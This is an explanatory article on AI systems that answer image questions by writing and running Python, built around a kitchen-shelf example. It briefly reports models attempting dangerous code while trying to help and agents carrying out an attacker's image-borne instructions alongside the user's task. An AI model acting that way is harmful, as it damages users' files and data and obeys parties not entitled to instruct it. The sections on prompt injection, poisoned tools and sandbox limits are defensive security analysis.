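# Running model-written code on images: security and reliability risks of program synthesis for visual reasoning

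## How a question about an image becomes running code

Visual program synthesis means answering a question about an image by having a model write a short program, usually in Python, and running it on the image. The program's output is either the answer or something the model uses to reach it. VisProg and ViperGPT, research systems from 2022 and 2023, did this with large language models, and the approach has since moved into consumer products. In January 2026, Google added it to Gemini 3 Flash under the name Agentic Vision. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) reports that running code raised the model's quality by 5 to 10 percent on most vision benchmarks.

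*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that answers directly takes in the image once and then reasons only in words. A detail it misses at the start therefore tends to stay missed. Code can crop the photo and enlarge the crop, and it can count and compare without arithmetic errors. But a computer is then running instructions that no person wrote and that, in ordinary use, no person reads first.

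### Models, tools, interpreters and sandboxes

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model (MLLM), takes images and text as input and produces text. That text may be an English sentence or a Python program. The program can do no harm until other software, the interpreter, carries it out instruction by instruction. The ordinary Python interpreter does not check whether a program is harmful, so the program can delete any folder that the account it runs under is allowed to delete.

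Generated programs usually leave the visual work to tools, which are functions for jobs such as cropping an image or finding objects in it. *ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a callable Python utility that takes structured input, such as a text query, an image or a web address, and returns evidence for the model's next step. Its base library has eight tools: three search the web or fetch pages, four work on images (cropping, locating objects that match a phrase, reading printed text, estimating depth), and one runs Python code. Several of the image tools wrap trained models, so a call to locate a kettle returns an estimate, which can be wrong.

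A model with a fixed set of tools can only choose among them. Writing code lets it combine them with loops and conditions into operations that no developer foresaw. Some systems also have a model write new tools. The model writes each of these generated tools from a tool description, a plain-language statement of what the tool should do.

The remaining part is the sandbox, an environment meant to limit what running code can read, change, use up or contact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *Sandbox*, defines the term as a controlled environment with restricted permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Visual systems cannot block all file access, because the code has to open the user's photo. *CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to answer visual questions with code, puts the photo in a temporary directory that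 only the current run can access. If a run fails, the sandbox discards the partial changes and returns to the last successful step.

### A worked example: red mugs on a kitchen shelf

Suppose a user photographs a kitchen shelf and asks, "How many red mugs are left of the kettle?" The system has one tool that a developer wrote, `find`, which takes an image and a phrase and returns a list of boxes, one around each matching object. It has nothing that compares positions. The missing tool has this description:

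> Given a photo, the name of the things to count and the name of a landmark, return the number of those things whose centres are left of the landmark's centre.

From that, a vision-language model might write:

```python
def count_left_of(photo, thing, landmark):
    landmark_box = find(photo, landmark)[0]
    count = 0
    for box in find(photo, thing):
        if box.center_x < landmark_box.center_x:
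            count = count + 1
    return count

print(count_left_of(photo, "red mug", "kettle"))
```

The last line applies the new tool to the user's photo. Suppose `find` returns one kettle, centred 610 pixels from the left edge, and four red mugs, centred at 140, 290, 455 and 820. The loop adds one to the count for each mug whose centre is less than 610 pixels from that edge. The program prints `3`, and the system answers, "Three red mugs are left of the kettle."

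The pattern comes from Surís, Menon and Vondrick's *ViperGPT* (2023), whose sample code decides whether a backpack is to the right of a man by comparing the horizontal centres of two boxes. They count it as an advantage that a person can read each step and inspect the intermediate values. This is true of the comparison but less so of `find`, which returns four boxes without giving reasons. The second line also contains an assumption that is easy to miss: `[0]` takes whichever kettle comes first in the list.

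### The result as answer, the result as evidence

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of code generation from visual input, distinguish two ways to use the program's result. In what they call direct programmatic solving, the result is the answer:

*C* = MLLM(*I*, *Q*)

*A* = Execute(*C*, *I*)

Here *I* is the image, *Q* is the question, MLLM is the vision-language model, and *C* is the program it writes. Execute runs the program on the image to produce the answer, *A*, and no later step could catch a mistake. In the shelf example, *C* is the code above and *A* is 3.

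In tool-augmented visual reasoning, the program produces evidence and the model then reads it:

*A* = MLLM(Execute(*C*, *I*), *Q*)

The symbols mean the same as before, but Execute(*C*, *I*) now returns a processed view of the image, such as a crop. In the shelf example, the program would crop and enlarge the part of the photo to the left of the kettle, and the model itself would count the mugs in the enlargement. Google's Agentic Vision works this way, in a loop that Doshi describes as "think, act, observe". The model plans, writes and runs Python, and receives the changed image as new input before it answers. In one demonstration, the question is how many digits a hand has, and the code draws a numbered box over each finger.

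The form a system uses determines where mistakes can enter. With direct solving, a wrong box from `find` goes straight into the answer. With tool-augmented reasoning, the model may notice a bad crop, but it may also be misled by one or misread a good one. Su and colleagues give the example of a model that tries to zoom in on a product to identify its material but crops the wooden table underneath instead, and may then produce a coherent, plausible analysis of wood grain.

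In systems that fit the survey's formula, *C* = MLLM(*I*, *Q*), the model receives the image before it writes the code, so text in a photo can change the program. ViperGPT's code generator received the question and descriptions of the available functions, but the image came in only at execution, so such text could influence the models that the program called but not the code itself.

### What goes in, and who controls it

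The formulas have two inputs, the image and the question. Working systems often take in more, and different people control the different parts.

| Input | In the shelf example | Who may control it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The sentence about the mugs | The user |
| Image pixels | Mugs, kettle and any writing visible in the photo | Whoever arranged the scene, took the photo or edited it |
| Image file | The stored file, with its name, format and embedded data such as date and place | Whoever created or last saved the file |
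| Tool descriptions | The text about counting things left of a landmark | The developer, or anyone who may add to the tool collection |
| Example programs | Sample solutions for the model to imitate | The developer, or whoever wrote the samples that the developer copied |
| Retrieved pages | A web page about the kettle, if the question called for one | The page's owner and anyone who can post on it |

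The pixels and the file have separate rows because the model receives only the pixels, while the interpreter opens the file, with whatever else it contains. Example programs matter because both ViperGPT and ToolSmith show them to the model so that it will write similar code. In a system that loops, the output of each program is also an input, since it goes back to the model before the model writes the next program.

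Only some of these people are entitled to give the model instructions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which describes the company's rules for its models' behaviour, lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, but not photos, and assigns each instruction a level of authority. The first version of those rules, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes (thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*), explicitly required models to treat any instruction inside an image, an attachment or a tool's output as information by default. Developers train models to follow this rule, but the interpreter does not enforce it. A prompt injection is text that a model obeys although it did not come from someone entitled to instruct it. When an image carries the text, it is an image-borne injection.

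### What the running code can reach

The shelf program needs only one photo, one tool and a moment of computing time, but what it could access depends on where it runs. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the security guide for its software library for building agents (programs in which a model chooses and takes actions), warns that the library runs generated code in the user's own environment by default. Running the program there puts four kinds of resource at risk.

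- Files. Besides the photo, these may include the user's documents or, on a shared server, photos that belong to other people.
- The network. Code with a connection can send data out, fetch more data, or contact other machines.
- Credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys that let software log in to other services. Keeping them out of the sandbox has a cost. In Hugging Face's simpler remote set-up the keys stay outside, and as a result code inside the sandbox cannot call a model, which rules out designs where several agents work together. For those designs the guide passes an access key in.
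- Computing time, along with memory and disk space. Sun and colleagues allow a new tool ten seconds for its trial run in ToolSmith, and Hugging Face's own interpreter caps the number of operations. Such caps leave gaps. The guide points out that a program with permission to use an ordinary image library could still fill a disk by saving pictures over and over.

*MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests agents with forged screen content meant to misdirect them, ties the risk to both how readily an agent follows visual instructions and what permissions it has. A model that is easily misled but can access only one photo can still give a bad answer, but it can do little else.

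### Four causes of harm

A model can write harmful code even if nobody has tampered with it. If asked to crop the shelf photo, it might save the crop under the original's name, overwriting the original. Hugging Face rates the risk from plain error as low, but notes that people have observed a language model attempting to run potentially dangerous code while trying to help.

It can also come from a malicious user. On a public service, the person who types the question may want the operator's files or free computing time. Asking the user to approve each action would not protect the operator, because the attacker would be the one giving approval.

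The attacker may be a third party who supplies the image without the user knowing it is malicious. The shelf photo might come from a seller's advertisement containing text addressed to the model. NIST calls attacks that plant instructions in data an agent will read "agent hijacking" and considers many current agents vulnerable to them. Screening the user's question would not help because the malicious instructions are in the image, but asking the user to confirm an unexpected action might.

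The remaining cause is a poisoned component, meaning a model, tool, tool description or example program that someone tampered with before the user ran the system. Hugging Face calls this risk extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure, but that judgement is about the model and does not apply to tools or examples gathered from many contributors.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the risks differently. It groups injected instructions with poisoned data, gives planted backdoors (hidden behaviours built into a model) their own heading, and adds harm from uncompromised models. It has no separate heading for malicious users. For code that runs on images, the four-way division seems more useful because it distinguishes possible attackers from the people they might hurt.

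### Crashes, wrong answers and breaches

Suppose `find` misses the kettle and returns an empty list. When the program tries to read the first item, Python stops with an error. This is an execution failure, meaning that the program crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing usable. Software can detect such failures automatically. The system can then try again or pass the question to a fallback model, which answers without a program.

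If `find` mistakes a red bowl on the left for a mug, the program still runs to the end and prints `4`. The result can also be wrong if the shelf holds two kettles and the wrong one comes first in the list. In a silent failure like this, the program returns a wrong result without raising an error, so the user has no sign of a problem. Guarding against crashes can even cause silent failures. One of ViperGPT's sample programs looks for a black cup on a table. If it finds no table, it treats the whole image as the table, and if no cup qualifies, it returns the first cup it found as a guess instead of reporting an error.

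A wrong answer can have causes other than a faulty program, though. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a system for visual agents that use tools, has a model diagnose the cause of each wrong answer. A tool may have returned wrong output, or the agent may have failed to call the tool it needed, ignored a correct output, or reasoned badly from good evidence. Sometimes the question or its official answer is defective.

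A security breach differs because it concerns what the code did to things outside the answer. Breaches are usually grouped under confidentiality (someone obtains data they should not have), integrity (someone changes data or software without permission) and availability (someone makes a service unusable). The shelf program could print a correct `3` and also send the photo to a stranger. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) observed agents in its tests completing the user's legitimate request and carrying out the attacker's instructions in the same run. The categories can overlap. A program stuck in an endless loop is an execution failure, and it is also an availability problem if it deprives other users' programs of computing time.

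Each kind of event therefore needs its own measurement. Error logs show execution failures, but finding silent failures requires testing with questions that have known answers. Neither method would detect the photo's theft, which would appear only in a record of the files the program opened and the machines it contacted.

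## What earlier and current systems let the generated program do

How much a generated program can do depends mainly on the language the model writes in and the functions the program may call, both of which developers choose. These choices differ across six research systems from 2022 to 2025. VisProg's programs can call 20 prepared functions and do little else, while the other five systems run ordinary Python. Each system would produce a different program for the shelf question, "How many red mugs are left of the kettle?" The programs below are illustrations in each system's published style, not recorded output.

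### VisProg: one prepared module per line

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) used GPT-3, a text-only language model, to write programs. The prompt contained sample questions, each with a program that the researchers had written by hand, and ended with the new question. GPT-3 followed these examples to write a program for the new question, without access to the image. For tests on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photos, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions and included up to 24 of them in each prompt.

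Each line of a VisProg program calls one module, which is VisProg's word for a tool, and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. For the shelf, GPT-3 might write:

```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='kettle')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
BOX1=Loc(image=IMAGE0, object='red mug')
ANSWER0=Count(bbox=BOX1)
RESULT=ANSWER0
```

The first `Loc` finds the kettle, `CropLeft` cuts out the part of the photo to its left, the second `Loc` finds the red mugs in that part, and `Count` counts their boxes. If `Loc` finds the objects correctly, the result is 3. The researchers built their own small interpreter to run the program. It keeps a list of names and values, which at first holds only the photo. For each line, it looks up the inputs, runs the module and adds the output to the list.

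The language has no command for opening a file or contacting another machine, so a program can do only what the modules allow. One module replaces an object in a photo with a generated one. Another, `List`, sends a question to GPT-3, so words from the user's request can leave the machine. A third, `Eval`, evaluates a short Python expression, for instance to turn a count into "yes" or "no", so how tightly the language restricts a program depends on which expressions `Eval` accepts. Developers can also register new modules, whose code can do anything that Python can.

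The same limits make some questions hard to express. To find which mug is closest to the kettle, a program would have to measure the distance for each mug and compare the results, but VisProg has no loop and no module for distances. The program would have to pass the whole question to `Vqa`, a module that uses a trained model to answer questions about an image, unless a developer wrote the missing module.

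On a subset of GQA, VisProg scored 50.5% by generating five programs per question and taking a majority vote. ViLT, the model behind `Vqa`, scored 47.8% when it answered the questions directly. With a single program per question, VisProg scored 48.2% using randomly chosen examples, only 0.4 points above ViLT, and 50.0% using a better-chosen set of 20.

VisProg shows the user the input and output of every step, and the user can reword the request if the program goes wrong. VisProg does not repair the program. Gupta and Kembhavi raised the share of correct results on image-editing tasks from 59.8% to 66.4% by inspecting the steps and rewording the requests.

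### ViperGPT: ordinary Python around supplied functions

Surís and colleagues described VisProg's programs as pseudocode and chose "unrestricted Python code" for ViperGPT. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a list of vision functions with the inputs and outputs of each, a short explanation and some sample programs. Codex did not see the code inside the functions. For the shelf, it might write:

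```python
def execute_command(image):
    photo = ImagePatch(image)
    kettles = photo.find("kettle")
    if len(kettles) == 0:
        return photo.simple_query("How many red mugs are left of the kettle?")
    count = 0
    for mug in photo.find("red mug"):
        if mug.horizontal_center < kettles[0].horizontal_center:
            count = count + 1
    return str(count)
```

The loop is the same as in the previous section's worked example, but a new branch comes before it. If `find` returns no kettle, the program falls back on BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and passes it the whole question. Several of ViperGPT's sample programs contain such a branch, so Codex tends to write one too. When that branch runs, the user gets BLIP-2's guess instead of a count.

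VisProg needs its own interpreter, while ViperGPT runs its generated programs in the standard Python interpreter. Surís and colleagues present this as a convenience, since the program can sort lists, work with dates and use Python's mathematics module without extra work by the developers. The standard interpreter also lets a program delete files and open network connections.

Surís and colleagues also tested how much Python itself contributes on RefCOCO, a benchmark in which the system must find the object that a phrase describes. They disabled the vision functions and the Python operations one at a time and measured how far the results fell. The Python operations mattered about as much as the vision functions. With everything enabled, ViperGPT scored 72.0%, against 55.0% for GLIP, the detector behind `find`.

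ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone. VisProg's score of 50.5% is not comparable with ViperGPT's, because Gupta and Kembhavi used a subset of the questions and different vision models.

### PyVision: no prepared vision tools

By 2025, the leading models could both take in images and write reliable code. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PyVision*, therefore removed the prepared vision functions. They gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet the question, the image and a Python interpreter with general libraries for handling images, numbers and statistics. These libraries can crop, rotate and measure, but they have no function that finds a kettle by name. The model has to locate the kettle itself and write its position into the code as a number. For a shelf photo 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, the first turn might be:

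```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
left_part = image_clue_0.crop((0, 0, 610, 800))
plt.imshow(left_part)
plt.show()
```

PyVision has already loaded the photo under the name `image_clue_0`. In ViperGPT the 610 would come from a detector. Here it is the model's own estimate. The cropped picture goes back to the model, which can choose a wider crop if this one cuts a mug in half. It might then check which objects are really red:

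```python
import numpy as np
pixels = np.array(left_part.convert("RGB"))
red = (pixels[:,:,0] > 150) & (pixels[:,:,1] < 90) & (pixels[:,:,2] < 90)
plt.imshow(red)
plt.show()
```

This displays a map of the pixels that have a lot of red and little green or blue. `left_part` is still available because PyVision keeps variables from one turn to the next. The model can then write more code or stop and give its answer. Each piece of code runs in a separate process, so a crash does not end the session.

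In one published run, the model had to identify a business from its small advertising board in a busy outdoor photo. It cropped the photo over three turns, read the word "YOGA" and correctly answered that the business was a yoga studio. Another task was to count the nested squares in a drawing. The code found ten outlines, and the model worked out that each square had an inner and an outer edge, so there were five squares. In a spot-the-difference puzzle, the code took the sensible approach of subtracting one picture from the other, but the model's list of differences was still partly wrong.

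Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared each model with and without PyVision on six benchmarks. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

- On V\*, which asks about small details in 191 high-resolution photos, GPT-4.1 rose from 68.1% to 75.9%. The gain of 7.8 points amounts to about 15 more correct answers.
- On VLMsAreBlind-mini, a set of simple geometric puzzles, Claude 4.0 Sonnet rose from 48.1% to 79.2%.
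- On V\*, Claude gained only 0.3 points, less than one question's worth, although it wrote more code than GPT-4.1 on every benchmark.
- Most of the other gains were between about 2 and 8 points.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that PyVision amplifies what a model already does well. The V\* results fit this conclusion, since GPT-4.1 started ahead of Claude and gained more, but the geometric puzzle results do not, since Claude started 19 points behind GPT-4.1 and finished ahead. A simpler explanation is that code helps most when exact pixel operations can settle the question, as with the nested squares. A model can crop a photo usefully only if it already knows roughly where to look.

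PyVision instructs the model not to use OpenCV or Pillow, although the paper lists both among the libraries that make the approach powerful. This is only an instruction to the model, so the interpreter would still run code that used either library if that library was installed.

### CodeVision and CodeDance: models trained to write image code

PyVision adds instructions to an already trained model. CodeVision and CodeDance, both from December 2025, instead train smaller open models to write image code. *ToolVision* (2026) describes CodeVision as part of a wider shift from a fixed list of tools to code that can call any image operation. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CodeVision, gives a practical reason for the shift, noting that a model trained on a fixed list may need retraining even if a developer only renames `crop` to `zoomin`.

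CodeVision concentrates on photos that are sideways, upside down or mirrored. If a phone saved the shelf photo upside down, the mugs on the left would appear on the right. ViperGPT's program would then fail silently, counting the wrong mugs. CodeVision would ideally start by turning the photo the right way up:

```python
photo = photo.rotate(180)
```

The model would then look at the result before cropping or counting. In the first of two training stages, it learned from about 5,000 worked examples that GPT-5 helped produce. Some included deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong tool or a missing import, and then showed how to read the error log, correct the code and try again. In the second stage, the model practised on about 40,000 questions. It was rewarded for right answers and for using the operations each question required, and penalised for wasteful steps.

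When Guo and colleagues skipped the first stage, the model made no meaningful progress, which they attribute to the enormous number of programs it could write. Limiting the model to a short list of tools, instead of general Python, would largely avoid this problem.

The version of CodeVision with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improved from 56.0% to 73.4% at reading text in rotated and mirrored images. On MVToolBench, where a model must both correct the orientation and zoom in on tiny text, it rose from 18.1% to 60.1%, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.6%. The researchers built MVToolBench around the same operations they had trained the model to use, so the result is more informative about the training than about code in general. On V\*, which other researchers built, the gain was smaller, from 74.6% to 83.7%.

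The trained model also used operations that were not in the second stage, such as sharpening an image or raising its contrast. In one case it combined five operations, three of them new. Guo and colleagues consider this a strength, and it is one for answering questions, but it also means that a developer cannot learn what the programs might do by listing the operations used in training.

*CodeDance* addresses a different problem, which is when to write code at all. The system learned from 34,000 examples and then practised with up to 6 turns per question, or 10 in the final tests. A failed run costs it 0.5 points of reward. The reward for successful tool calls depends on how hard the question is, through this factor:

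*d* = σ(4(0.5 − μ)) − 0.2

Here μ is the share of the model's attempts at the question that were correct, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If every attempt fails, *d* is about 0.68, so successful tool calls earn a clear bonus. If every attempt succeeds, *d* is about −0.08, so tool calls incur a small penalty. *d* changes sign when about 85% of the attempts are correct. *ToolVision* objects to rewards of this kind because a low success rate does not show that a tool would help. The model may be unable to answer the question even with tools.

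For the shelf question, CodeDance might draw a box around each red mug and count the boxes, as it did with other objects in a published run. It might also answer without writing code. In a comparison of reward schemes, the version with this reward averaged 1.00 turns on two counting benchmarks, so it probably answered at once. On CountBench, one of the two, the full system improved from 76.5% to 91.2%. If it too answered at once, that gain came from the training, not from running code on the test images.

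### NePTune: Python that keeps track of doubt

*NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) goes back to supplied functions and a single program. The paper argues that VisProg and ViperGPT are brittle because they turn every visual judgement into a firm decision, so one early mistake can spoil the rest. NePTune uses degrees of confidence instead.

A language model first writes the program from the question alone and names the objects that matter. A detector then marks every possible mug and kettle in the photo. When the program runs, a vision-language model looks at each candidate and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The function `score` converts its preference into a number:

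*s* = *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*)

where *y* and *n* are the model's raw scores for the words "Yes" and "No". A result near 1 is a confident yes. A simplified program for the shelf would be:

```python
red = score("Is the object in the red bounding box red?", num_objects=1)
mug = score("Is the object in the red bounding box a mug?", num_objects=1)
left = score("Is the object in the red bounding box left of the kettle?", num_objects=1)
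print((red & mug & left).count())
```

The "red bounding box" is a frame that NePTune draws around one candidate at a time. The `&` sign normally means "and". Here it takes the smallest of the scores, and `count()` adds up what remains. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Red | Mug | Left of kettle | Smallest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mug | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
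| Second mug | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Third mug | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fourth mug, right of the kettle | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kettle | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The total is 2.84, which rounds to 3. A mug with an uncertain score lowers the total slightly, whereas a yes-or-no decision might have left that mug out entirely. But the method can overcount on a crowded shelf, where ten objects that each scored 0.1 would together add a whole mug.

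On CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, NePTune scored 92.65% and ViperGPT 36.05%. InternVL2.5, the vision-language model that NePTune consults, scored 90.25% on its own, so the program accounts for only 2.4 points of NePTune's lead over ViperGPT. The program helped most with counting, where it raised accuracy from 74.60% to 87.10%. When NePTune used Qwen2-VL instead, the program lowered CLEVR accuracy from 93.55% to 82.55%.

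### The six systems compared

| System | Language | Who wrote the tools | Turns | On an error | What the code could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | One module call per line | Developers | One program | No automatic retry; the user can inspect the steps and reword the request | Whatever the 20 modules do, including queries to GPT-3 |
| ViperGPT | Python | Developers | One program | Only what the program itself handles | Whatever the Python process may reach |
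| PyVision | Python | The model, from general libraries | As many as the model chooses | The session continues, and the model can revise | Whatever the separate process may reach |
| CodeVision | Python | The model, from general libraries | Several, with a training penalty for extra ones | The model reads the error log and retries | Any function or library in its runtime |
| CodeDance | Python | The model, from general libraries | Up to 10 in tests | Variables return to the last successful step, and the model sees the log | Python in a sandbox, with a separate directory for each run and a few calls disabled |
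| NePTune | Python with added logic | Developers | One program | No automatic retry | Whatever the Python process may reach |

Most of the table restates the developers' descriptions, but the last column is an inference from the designs. The experiments in these papers score answers and do not test what a harmful program could reach.

The systems also differ in what the model is given when it writes the code. In VisProg and NePTune, as in ViperGPT, it has only the question. Text in the photo can still affect which lines run. NePTune's other function, `query`, returns text from a vision-language model, and the program's next step may depend on that text. In PyVision, CodeVision and CodeDance, the model receives the photo first and then the output of each run. A misleading image can therefore influence the code at several points, though the model can also detect the problem at several points.

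### What a restricted language protects and what it costs

A restricted language limits both the damage a program can do and the questions it can answer. General Python allows more of both. If GPT-3 wrote a faulty VisProg program for the shelf, the result might be a wrong count or a badly edited copy of the photo, but the program could not delete the user's documents unless a module made that possible. In Python, the sandbox has to prevent such deletions. *CodeDance* acknowledges that malicious users could exploit such models for "unsafe automation" and recommends safety filters and limits on use.

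This half of the trade-off follows from the designs, while there are some measurements of the other half, usefulness. Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested a version of NePTune whose programs could only state logical conditions, such as "red and left of the kettle". It correctly answered 68.48% of a set of human-written questions about CLEVR scenes. Adding Python's loops, branches and variables raised this to 87.67%. This is the cleanest evidence of the six that a fuller language helps, because the vision-language model stayed the same.

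Some questions may need free-form code. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) describes tasks that require several steps of calculation on pixel values, with more precision than a person could manage by eye. "What percentage of the shelf photo is red?" is one such question, which a few lines of Python would answer and cropping and zooming would not.

Many questions, such as those in visual search, use little of Python's extra power. On V\*, a visual search benchmark, more than 83% of the tools that PyVision's models wrote were simple crops, which VisProg already offered in 2022. Guo and colleagues report that cropping tools often improve accuracy by only 2 to 5%, and that training without tools can match this gain.

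Giving the generated program more freedom does not guarantee better answers. Kamali and Kordjamshidi ran VisProg and ViperGPT, which writes unrestricted Python, on three harder tasks with CLEVR scenes. VisProg did better at finding a described object (35% against 8%) and at completing a pattern of shapes (51% against 4%), while ViperGPT did better on visual puzzles (34% against 27%). The two systems use different vision models, so the language may not be the cause of these differences, but the results show no overall advantage for unrestricted Python.

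Kamali and Kordjamshidi found that programs in restricted languages crashed more often than programs in Python, even though a restricted language leaves less to get wrong. They had GPT-4o write programs for several systems and recorded how many ran without an error. On the human-written CLEVR questions, 64% of programs ran for LEFT and 70% for NeSyCoCo, which both use specialised logical notations, compared with 95% for ViperGPT and 97% for NePTune, which use Python. On a set of difficult descriptions of objects in photos, only 23% ran for NAVER, which uses a logic language called ProbLog. They attribute these results to language models having seen a great deal of Python and having difficulty writing strict, unfamiliar notations.

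That explanation is plausible but incomplete. On the same photos, NePTune's programs ran 99% of the time and ViperGPT's only 49%, although both are in Python, so the design of the supplied functions matters too. The test did not include VisProg, whose notation looks much like Python and may have been easier for GPT-3 to write than ProbLog.

An interpreter could offer more than VisProg's language but less than full Python by allowing loops, branches and variables while blocking access to files and the network. These three features raised NePTune's score by 19 points, and file and network access did not contribute. Such an interpreter should therefore keep most of the benefit for systems like NePTune and ViperGPT, whose programs need only arithmetic and a few supplied functions. None of the six papers tests this design. It would be harder to apply to PyVision, CodeVision and CodeDance, because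 their programs depend on large image libraries that can open and save files.

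## Turning a tool description into a working function

Most of the programs described so far serve one question and are then discarded. A system can also keep a function and offer it again for later questions. This saves the model from solving the same problem twice, but it also preserves any bug in the function. ToolSmith, published in November 2026, builds a collection of such functions for agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. It starts from the eight base tools described earlier. Sun and colleagues derive the descriptions of new tools from questions that the agent got wrong, so no person has to write them.

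### From a wrong answer to a described need

The agent first attempts 9,174 practice questions with known answers, and a language model marks the results. For each wrong answer, a model then looks at the question, the correct answer, the tools the agent called and any recent error messages. It chooses one of four explanations:

- The agent lacked a tool.
- It had the right tool but used it wrongly.
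- Its searches returned poor results.
- The question was ambiguous.

A failure leads to new code only if the model attributes it to a missing tool. The model then also notes what kind of input the tool should take, where it should find information and what it should extract. If the shelf question were among the practice questions, the note might describe a tool that takes a photo and two object names, and counts the objects of one kind to the left of the other. The model can also mistake a badly worded search for a missing tool, which leads to an unnecessary tool.

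Many failed questions call for much the same tool, so ToolSmith sorts the needs into 500 groups by similarity and continues with one example from each. This produced 264 tools, compared with 145 from 250 groups and 298 from 750. The number of groups made little difference to a small agent's accuracy, which stayed between 57.39% and 58.00% on FVQA, a set of questions about images that require outside facts.

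### Reusing a tool or writing a new one

ToolSmith next checks whether an existing tool already covers the need. It compares the text of the need with the description of every tool in the catalogue:

ρ(*g*) = max over *t* of cos(tfidf(*g*), tfidf(*d*ₜ))

Here *g* is the text of the need and *d*ₜ is the description of tool *t*. Tfidf turns a text into a list of word weights, with high weights for words that are common in that text and rare in others. Cos, the cosine, measures how much two such lists overlap, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same mix of words. ρ is the highest cosine between the need and any tool description in the catalogue. If ρ is above 0.40, the system treats the need as covered and writes nothing.

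This comparison measures only word overlap. "Count the mugs left of the kettle" and "tally cups on one side of a pot" would get a low score, although one function might do both jobs. Sun and colleagues consider word overlap good enough because tool descriptions are short and use a small vocabulary. A bigger problem is that the system compares only the descriptions and never checks the code. If the catalogue holds a broken counting tool with a good description, later needs for a counting tool will match that description, and the system will not write a working replacement.

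### Writing, checking and storing the code

If no description matches, a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) writes the tool. It receives the failed question, the reason for the failure, the tools the agent tried and the type of answer expected. It also gets six example tools to imitate and one example of what to avoid. It returns Python code, a list of inputs and a short description, so the same model writes both the function and the description agents later use to find it.

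The instructions allow four general Python libraries but require the model to use the base tools for searching and image analysis. They also forbid hard-coded answers. In a counting tool, for instance, "red mug" and "kettle" should be inputs rather than words fixed in the code.

The new tool then has to pass two checks. Software scans the code for forbidden operations, such as assembling and running further code, then runs the tool once on a minimal made-up input. It rejects the tool if it finds a forbidden operation or if the run crashes or times out. The trial can show that the code runs, but not that the result is correct, because a made-up input has no correct answer to compare it with.

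For the other check, a language model reads the code without running it and scores it from 0 to 5 on whether the inputs determine the result, whether the description fits a class of questions and not just one case, whether the code handles empty or invalid input, and whether the tool addresses the original question. The tool passes if its average is at least 3 and no score is below 1. This threshold is lenient because it can pass a tool with hard-coded results. Such results get a 0 or 1 under the scoring guide, but a tool with scores of 1, 4, 4 and 4 averages 3.25 and passes.

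Neither check runs the tool on the question that prompted it, even though the system has both the question and the correct answer. Such a test would not prove that a tool works in general, but it would catch tools that fail on the question the model wrote them for.

After a rejection, the model receives its previous code with a short explanation and tries again, up to twice. Sun and colleagues found that most retries either passed on the second attempt or stayed wrong for the same reason. When a tool passes, the system compares its description with those of existing tools once more. It drops the tool as a duplicate if it scores 0.55 or more against any of them, and otherwise adds it to the catalogue.

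When a new question arrives, ToolSmith retrieves the ten tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the question and adds the eight base tools. Showing the agent all 264 tools would make it harder to choose well. The agent sees each tool's name, inputs and description, and can call it without seeing the code.

The whole process took under three hours and cost about $41, or 16 cents per tool. Having a programmer review each tool would cost far more, which helps explain why ToolSmith uses a model instead.

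### Code written on the spot

ToolSmith's code-execution tool, one of its base tools, turns a description into running code more directly. The agent can give it a Python snippet or state a goal in plain language, in which case a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes the snippet. The results of earlier tool calls are available as named variables.

For the shelf question, the agent might first call the tool that locates objects, once for the mugs and once for the kettle. It could then ask the code-execution tool to "count the mugs that are left of the kettle". The small model would write a loop over the boxes, and the tool would run the loop and return the printed output and the values of the variables.

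When the work is split this way, the agent and the small model can interpret the same description differently. For example, "left of the kettle" could mean that a mug's centre is left of the kettle's centre, or that the whole mug is left of the whole kettle. If the agent uses the first meaning and the small model implements the second, they can arrive at different counts, and Python will not report an error. The review described above applies to tools that join the catalogue, not to these snippets, which resemble the single-use programs whose failure rates the next section covers.

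### How many tools passed, and how much they helped

Sun and colleagues compared three models as tool writers on the same 300 practice questions from FVQA. In a separate experiment with the full set of practice questions, they measured how each writer's tools changed the accuracy of an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B. The "neither" column below is the number of needs minus admitted tools and duplicates.

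| Tool writer | Needs found | Admitted | Duplicates | Neither | Agent's accuracy on FVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base tools only) | – | – | – | – | 55.00% |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 50 (68%) | 23 | 0 | 58.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83 | 67 (81%) | 6 | 10 | 56.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83 | 24 (29%) | 17 | 42 | 52.00% |

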